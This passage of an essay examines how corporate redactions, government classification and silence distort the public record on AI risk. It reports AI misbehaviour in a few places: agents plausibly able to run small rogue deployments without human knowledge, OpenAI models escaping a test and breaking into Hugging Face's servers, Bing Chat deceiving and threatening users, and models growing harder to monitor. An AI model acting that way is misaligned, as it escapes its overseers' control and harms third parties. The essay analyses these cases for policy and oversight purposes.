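This reduces the weight of a published reassurance, though it isn't evidence that the model was dangerous. Suppose a reader halved the odds of high risk because of the survey result, a log-likelihood ratio of about −0.7. After seeing the questionnaire, the reader might instead reduce the odds by only a fifth, or about −0.2. Leaving out the questionnaire would have tilted the record toward complacency by about 0.5, even though the company had published the survey result. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer.

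### When the cuts covered most of the evidence

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators see information the company says it can't publish for safety or commercial reasons, then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The team's first major subject was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

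METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

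The March finding that redactions had little influence therefore can't be applied to every subject. In March the reviewers had mainly examined a report Anthropic had written for publication, with a few passages removed. In the autumn they could look through internal material that nobody had prepared for outsiders. The question was also close to a trade secret, since anything that explains why a company's research is speeding up could help a competitor speed up its own.

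It is less clear which way these cuts bias the record. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

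Anthropic sounded more certain in the public version than in the private one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

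The gap between 1.97 and two hardly matters, but the public version also left out Anthropic's doubt, which matters because readers would have thought the company was sure that the factor was below two. They also missed a reassuring detail, that Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high. On balance, the public wording was modestly biased toward complacency about what the models could do.

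### Four companies and a silent exit

These reviews all covered one company, Anthropic, which had agreed to be examined. In May 2026, METR published a broader review covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models and extensive non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The evaluators wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information could be disclosed. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

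METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such a deployment highly robust. This finding is compatible with the "very low" risk in the Anthropic reviews, because a small rogue deployment falls far short of a catastrophe. The report at least shows that an alarming conclusion drawn partly from secret information can reach the public.

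METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise, and acknowledged that this was a judgment call. The companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag each removal.

The companies could also leave the exercise unannounced at any point before they approved the release of their information. Suppose ten companies join, two have troubling results, and one of those two leaves. Readers will see one company in nine with troubling results instead of two in ten, and they won't know that one is missing, so the silence protects the company with bad news, as in Dye's model.

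### What reviewers may publish

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March and May 2026 reviews of its reports. It could also veto a lighter review that October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic blocked none of them, and the only redaction was the reworded passage in March. METR was free to say throughout the March and May reviews that they were under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous and done less damage to the public record than one the public didn't know about.

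OpenAI's terms were also restrictive. Its communications and legal team had to review and approve the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. For the earlier GPT-5 evaluation, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

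A reviewer may also hold back without being asked. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the Frontier Risk Report. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In effect, METR is a trusted reviewer that the companies have chosen and can stop inviting.

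Nearly all of these limits bias the reviews toward understating risk. METR doesn't mention also leaving out weak claims that would flatter a company, and a company with bad results has the most reason to leave, use its veto or never take part. The claims METR omitted were probably minor, since it considered them weakly supported or irrelevant. A company's silent exit could do much more damage, because it can remove everything the evaluators learned about that company.

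There may also be some pressure in the other direction. METR exists to look for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and it may examine a company's reassurances more closely than its admissions. That could make its lists of objections longer than a neutral reader's, but it would not restore a review that a company had blocked.

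## Government classification and unpublished evaluations

METR's reviewers could at least tell the public which way the private evidence had shifted their views, but staff at a government agency that tests AI models often can't. They may also have evidence that no private reviewer can get, such as intelligence on how foreign hackers use AI.

The main public tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies voluntarily let it test their models, sometimes before release. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has also taken part in a separate, classified set of tests. Britain's tester is the UK AI Security Institute.

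Governments classify only part of what they withhold. Someone who leaks a classified test score may go to prison, but an unclassified report can stay unpublished just because nobody in authority approves its release. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request such a report if a federal agency holds it, though the agency may refuse to hand over trade secrets, legal advice or internal deliberations. Requesters can't use FOIA to get properly classified records or files that only a company holds. Agencies also don't have to run a test or write up a result in response to a request, so a worrying result that a tester passed on only by word of mouth can't be obtained this way.

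### The NIST report that nobody released

In October 2024 a few dozen researchers met at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, for a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Over two days they found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, including by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. NIST helped organise the exercise but never published the report on it, which was ready around the time the Trump administration took office in January 2025. In *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, Will Knight of *Wired* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the new administration.

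The 139 failures are weak evidence of high risk, because determined testers could get past the safeguards of almost any AI system in 2024 and would probably have found many failures even if the risk was low. The gaps that the exercise exposed in NIST's own guidance on assessing AI systems matter more, because companies were using that guidance to decide what to test. Withholding the report made the public record too reassuring about how well safeguards and safety tests worked at the time. The loss is probably small today, since developers have replaced most of the systems involved.

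### The June 2026 order and CAISI's silence

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued to see the results, describes both in its *Complaint* (2026). The benchmarking process would decide when a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers would give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before anyone else. The order did not designate the framework as classified.

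The benchmarks measure what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, so even the company that built a model may not learn how it scored.

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. A developer could train a model on them and inflate its score, and a realistic attack scenario might teach an enemy something. As with companies' own tests, neither reason requires keeping the scores secret. Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* and argues that the benchmarks themselves should be public. Taylor points out that AI's abilities are growing rapidly while people's ability to check them is not. Public benchmarks would let outsiders repeat the government's tests, but would also make the scores easier to game.

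A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies. The *Journal*'s sources were anonymous, and a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

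Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26. Budd (2026) supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In an August 13 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why the unit had lost two directors since April (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He objected mainly that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study both in its own AI plan.

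The specific CAISI findings that Budd and Khanna cited were all about Chinese models. If officials respond to this kind of pressure, CAISI could publish more without saying anything new about American models.

### What CAISI has published since

CAISI still published some work after the reported instruction. On July 23, about six weeks later, it and the UK institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST (2026) reported that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself when instructed to and given initial access. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed-weight models, whose developers keep the trained system private, succeeded in six and seven. According to the assessment, the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, setting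 off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way in.

In November CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), asked for comments on draft advice about testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns uplift, the extra help AI gives someone attempting a task. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Guidance on method helps other testers, but it doesn't reveal what the government found when it tested a particular model.

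*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on November 8 that the unit had stopped publishing its research. The claim is too broad if it includes Kimi K3, but it appears to be right about leading American models. The imbalance between countries also began before the June order. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared in September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed that autumn, and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in May 2026. All three covered Chinese models, whereas in late 2024 the unit, under an earlier name, had published tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models conducted jointly with the UK institute.

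Officials have had access to American models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The results of any tests officials ran on these models would have been at least as relevant to American users as the results for Kimi K3.

Suppose an agency tests the safeguards of four American and four Chinese models and finds that two in each group fail. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see two Chinese failures and no American ones. They may conclude that weak safeguards are a Chinese problem, even though every published result is accurate.

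This does not make Chinese models look worse in every respect. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones, which is alarming, but they also performed worse, which is reassuring about what they can do. The imbalance also has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, so CAISI can test them and publish the results without negotiating with the developer, whereas an American company that lends the government an unreleased model can ask for confidentiality in return.

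### What the lawsuit brought out

By August 3 the voluntary framework was ready, but the White House declined to reveal its contents. An unnamed official told reporters that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the executive order did not require officials to publish them.

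Defenders of this secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had called for publication. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework while considering its own AI rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

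Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 and sued four government offices on September 1. It said it wanted only the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms for taking part and the names of those involved, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

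Later in September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index, which describes each record without revealing its contents, on its website. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details.

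| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

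The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework since then. US rules allow an agency to classify a document after someone requests it, if senior officials supervise the decision. A judge can review whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6.

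Despite the blacked-out pages, the index shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were clearing selected organisations for early access to a covered model. The government had therefore judged at least one model powerful enough to fall under the framework. That is mildly alarming, although outsiders can't tell how alarming without knowing the classified threshold.

The framework is a set of rules and may contain no findings about AI risk, but without it outsiders can't interpret the government's public actions. Suppose a company delays a launch by two weeks after a government review. If reviewers delay 60 percent of dangerous models and 50 percent of safe ones, the delay has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the public learns almost nothing from it. If they delay 60 percent of dangerous models and only 5 percent of safe ones, the ratio is 12. Publishing the criteria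 would help people judge which case applies, without releasing any test results.

### Britain's published results

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute also published facts that make the result less alarming. It had run the models with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start.

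That same month the institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Neither publication explained how to carry out an attack. A government can evidently release alarming scores while worrying about misuse, so security concerns alone don't explain why the US government has released so little about American models. But the two governments are in different positions. The NSA gathers intelligence partly by breaking into foreign networks, and it might see a model's hacking skills as a tool and not want to reveal how strong they are.

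The British record could also be biased toward striking results. The Associated Press put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The UK institute may find its spending easier to justify with striking results than with uneventful ones. Its publication of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures is evidence against this bias, but nobody outside the institute knows how many uneventful tests it has left unpublished.

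The loss of access is a bigger threat to the record. In September 2026, AI companies were reportedly reluctant to give the institute their new models. The secret American framework may be one reason. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Thirty days of exclusive American access could also leave the British testers too little time before a launch. Companies did not cut the British testers off altogether, since testing a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off normally requires the developer's help.

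If companies start refusing, those that expect bad results will have the most reason to refuse. Refusals would therefore make the public record more reassuring. Fear of further refusals might also lead the institute to soften what it writes, as METR admitted doing to some extent.

### Embarrassment, security and bargaining

Officials who fear political embarrassment hide whatever contradicts their policy. Under an administration that wants AI companies to police themselves, they usually hide bad news about American models. But when the government has just restricted a model, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's in June, a test showing that the model was no more dangerous than its rivals would embarrass them. Hiding such a test can make the public record too alarming.

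Security concerns mostly hide evidence that models are good at dangerous things, but when officials classify an entire benchmark, they hide the low scores too. Suppose the NSA runs ten tests and gets six alarming results with a log-likelihood ratio of +0.4 each, and four reassuring ones of −0.2 each. Keeping all ten secret removes a net +1.6 from the public record, which biases it toward complacency by that amount. If only two results were alarming and eight were reassuring, secrecy would remove a net −0.8 and bias the record toward alarm. During the American "missile gap" scare around 1960, for example, the secret evidence was more reassuring than what the public believed.

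Agreements between governments and companies hide information that the companies don't want known. The government withholds the names of the trusted partners because they came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Promises of confidentiality help officials get early access, and they could also cover a model's weaknesses. An agency might also find a flaw in a company's safeguards and agree to say nothing if the company fixes it. The public would then not learn about either the flaw or the fix. People would have trusted the safeguards too much before the fix, and might trust them too little afterwards.

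Outsiders can rarely tell why a finding went unpublished. Fear of cyberattacks could explain why CAISI published nothing about Mythos, but it doesn't explain the missing findings on Chinese censorship, which would be of no use to a hacker. Those might have disappeared because of diplomacy with Beijing, a change of priorities or a shortage of staff. The Associated Press also found disagreement about the unit's informal new duty to report to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

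### Capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and forecasts

Government secrecy probably distorts the record most on what models can do. The classified benchmarks cover cyberattacks, where the best models have improved very quickly, so the missing scores for American models are more likely to be alarming than reassuring. British results and companies' own reports fill part of the gap. However, the NSA may have tested models against well-defended networks and found that they did much worse than in simulations like Zero Energy, in which case publishing the results would calm people. For biological weapons, too little is public about the government's tests of models to support a guess in either direction.

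The public record on how American models behave depends much more on companies than on governments. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published an analysis based on some 1,300 transcripts. Hugging Face also released its own findings, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet for long. Protect Democracy complains that outside evaluators don't know whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure. If officials have seen similar behaviour in tests that harmed nobody, the public may never find out, and the record will be too reassuring. The missing work on propaganda and censorship makes the record on Chinese models too reassuring as well.

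CAISI and the UK institute jointly reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but CAISI has published no comparable recent report on an American model. The public record therefore probably makes American safeguards look better than they are, both on their own and compared with Chinese ones. If CAISI had tested American safeguards and found that they held, the record would instead make them look worse than they are.

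Nobody outside government can say which way secrecy biases long-run forecasts. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign AI programme is further ahead than it looks, or that it is struggling. Forecasts of catastrophe also depend partly on how well governments would respond to a dangerous model. If the seven pages of the withheld framework describe a strict and competent review, hiding them makes the future look more dangerous than it is. If they describe a cursory one, people who assume that the government is managing the risk are too optimistic.

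## What skeptics leave unsaid, and their reasons

Unlike officials who classify test results, people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely usually have no evidence to hide, and most of what they leave unsaid was never written down. The main exceptions are executives and investors who play down the risk in public but see evidence from inside companies. If they withhold some of it for fear of regulation, it is probably alarming. A professor who considers extinction a silly subject may decline to discuss it because a reply would make it look respectable. Other people read the arguments for AI risk, find them weak and go back to their own work. When professors or unconvinced readers stay silent, the public record lacks a reassuring argument, or at least evidence that a competent person did not believe the alarming one.

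### Companies, investors and political money

In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that explaining the choices that led to this behaviour would have helped other researchers but would not have served Microsoft's public relations interests. Microsoft would have had more reason to publish a reassuring explanation, such as a rushed launch of an otherwise ordinary model, but it may have withheld one anyway.

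Public dismissals of the risk often come from people with money at stake. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the worries "made up" in September 2026, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so a slowdown would cost it sales. That gives Huang a reason to keep quiet about any worries of his own, though nothing public shows that he has any.

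Political spending can also keep people quiet. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

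A lawmaker who sees that much money spent on one primary may decide not to hold a hearing on AI accidents, which would keep witnesses' testimony out of the public record. Molly White, who tracks similar spending by the cryptocurrency industry, thinks much of that industry's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that most of the money the two industries spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, likewise found that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost, so the fear may fade. Public First can frighten lawmakers too, and neither network was paying anyone to publish evidence.

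A scientist may have a rival research programme to defend. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, now runs the company AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames recent incidents with runaway AI agents on poor human oversight and badly designed systems. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul that October he called an AI takeover science fiction. He also said there that today's AI doesn't understand the physical world well enough, so robots will need a completely new kind of system that predicts what to do next. AMI Labs is trying to build such systems, so LeCun has a commercial reason to stress what language models can't do and to say little about any dangers in his own approach.

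However, LeCun held this opinion before his company existed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) listed him as putting the risk at effectively zero when he worked at Meta, although Meta had its own reasons to like that message.

### Who gains from fear, and who gains from doubt

Some critics think the warnings themselves are self-interested. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, begins with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. According to Kayser-Bril, AI companies have a new strategy of drawing attention to possible future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they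 have made.

The evidence is mostly timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril has no document showing a plan, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a similar complaint about data centres and military AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings also advertise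 how powerful the technology is.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who answered Jessica Taylor in 2019, thinks these stories are plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he points out that Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more.

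That is good evidence that company leaders mean what they say and did not invent the worry. Their warnings may still crowd out other subjects, even if they are sincere. The warnings have worked poorly as advertising. LeCun, who wants people to be less afraid, called them the worst marketing campaign imaginable, and Sledge found AI super PACs avoiding contested races as the public turned against the technology.

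Casper and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that calls for more evidence serve the industry. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies paid for slanted science and then told the press that nobody knew enough to act. To show how similar the language is, they invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill.

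Casper and colleagues' most concrete example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which seventeen authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of them had business ties that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had helped to found AI or data companies. A note added in October 2024 said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify those affiliations. Readers would want to know about these ties, though they don't make the article's argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as an ally of industry. They want governments to respond to the lack of evidence by regulating *how* companies develop AI, which would produce more evidence.

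An industry can profit both from spreading fear and from demanding proof, because the two can concern different claims. A court can't act on a warning about superintelligence in ten years, but evidence that a current product harms its users can lose a company a lawsuit. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial over whether social media is addictive by design, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame their products. A company that followed both incentives would talk freely about the distant future and guard its data on present harms. The public record would then lean toward alarm about the future and complacency about present harms.

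### Academics who stay out of it

Some biologists refuse to debate creationists because sharing a stage would suggest that there are two respectable sides. An academic who regards human extinction from AI as science fiction can refuse to discuss it for the same reason. This denies the claim some publicity, but people who want to know what is wrong with it don't get an answer.

Field's survey gives some idea of how many AI experts stay out of the debate. It collected 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. About 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42 percent that human-level AI was too far off to be worth worrying about. Yet 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This idea, which is central to the case for catastrophe, is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same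 things as means to those goals, such as their own survival. (The survey's summary gives the share who had heard of the idea as only 21 percent, which doesn't match its table.) The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such ideas.

Field concludes that safety researchers need to explain their basic ideas better. But we would see the same pattern if skeptics had come across an early version of the argument, thought it was weak and stopped reading. They would then know little about the later steps *because* they were unconvinced.

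Academics may also leave alarming things unsaid. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty had at some time worked for a big technology company or taken its money. It also cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, which found that 2 percent mentioned any possible harm. The papers' authors may have thought such harms had no place in a paper about a faster algorithm, but leaving them out has much the same effect on readers whatever the reason.

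### The rebuttal that nobody writes

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on what happens to a debate when most unconvinced people leave it. People who find the first argument for an unusual claim weak drop out, and those who find it strong stay for the next one. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well may believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

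Suppose 10,000 people start listening to a five-step argument, and at each step 70 percent of those still listening accept it and the rest leave. About 2,400 people hear the last step and 1,681 accept it, which is 70 percent of those who heard the whole argument but 17 percent of those who started. The other 8,319 rejected different steps, and most people who heard any given step disagree with those who rejected it. Now suppose that one in five of the convinced writes an essay, but only one in a hundred of the unconvinced does. The public will find about 336 essays in favour and 83 against.

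These missing rebuttals are more like tests that nobody ran than test results that somebody withheld. Nobody has worked these objections out, and they might have failed if someone had. The record certainly lacks the 8,319 verdicts, however.

The commenter Raemon replied that critics had engaged, but badly. Raemon had at first distrusted the arguments for AI risk because a clever person might have made them sound better than they were. Raemon then spent four years reading the replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and became more worried because many did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that poor replies are some evidence for the arguments, but thought the filter limits how much anyone can learn this way. The people who could have written good replies may have left earliest. 1a3orn added that a movement with a *worse* opening argument will face fewer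 objections to its later ones, much as an implausible scam email puts off everyone except the people likely to pay. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Some careful rebuttals exist, including one from people who study the risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the standard argument, while allowing that other writers may already have filled them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has also replied at length. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that AI poses many real dangers, but complains that nobody has explained with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with bad motives would manage to kill everyone. He had earlier reviewed in detail *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. According to Marcus, *The New York Times Book Review* had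 compared the book to Scientology. Such a comparison takes far less work than a detailed review and gives readers almost nothing to check.

Skeptics have probably had more incentive to publish rebuttals since extinction became front-page news in September 2026, because a rebuttal now reaches a large audience. Marcus published his within two days of the resignation that set off the coverage.

### Ridicule in both directions

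Critics of AI have long complained of rough treatment. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He argued that the field's early successes would not lead to human-like intelligence, just as the alchemists' had not led to gold. Dreyfus later said that colleagues in AI were afraid to be seen having lunch with him, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum recalled making a point of eating with him. When a chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, AI researchers publicized the loss. Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, answered the paper in 1968 with a long memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

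Marcus has had similar treatment. In March 2022 he published an essay arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall. The next month Sam Altman of OpenAI wished on Twitter for the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic", which Marcus took to be about him. Language models have improved enormously since then, which has made him easier to ridicule. But he testified beside Altman in the US Senate in 2023 and still has a large audience. Dreyfus also went on to write books. Ridicule didn't silence either man, but the public record can't show how many other critics it discouraged.

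People who fear AI have the same complaint. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and said that effective altruists at AI companies are paranoid. Marcus noticed strangers spreading falsehoods about Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started the September coverage. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private. If Coxon is right, even the companies' public warnings understate how worried their leaders are.

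Alexander observed in 2019 that both sides feel silenced, which is a good reason not to treat the feeling as evidence for either. But the pressures may not cancel out, because they depend on where a person works. Someone at Anthropic who thinks the danger is exaggerated may hesitate to say so among colleagues who believe AI could kill everyone, while an academic whose colleagues laugh at that idea may hide a growing fear of it. The public may lose more when the Anthropic employee stays silent, because that person has probably seen unreleased models.

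### What researchers say when someone asks

Surveys can recover some of the missing views, since ticking a box takes less effort than writing a rebuttal. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, reports the largest. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, led by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, seems to contradict it.

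| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4 percent named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues | How likely is an outcome as bad as human extinction? | 38 to 51 percent said at least 10 percent, depending on the wording |
| Field | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77 percent agreed |

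All three results can be true at once. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The first figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), general safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these total at most 12 percent, since one answer could fall into several categories. Malicious use was the largest category, at 10.6 percent.

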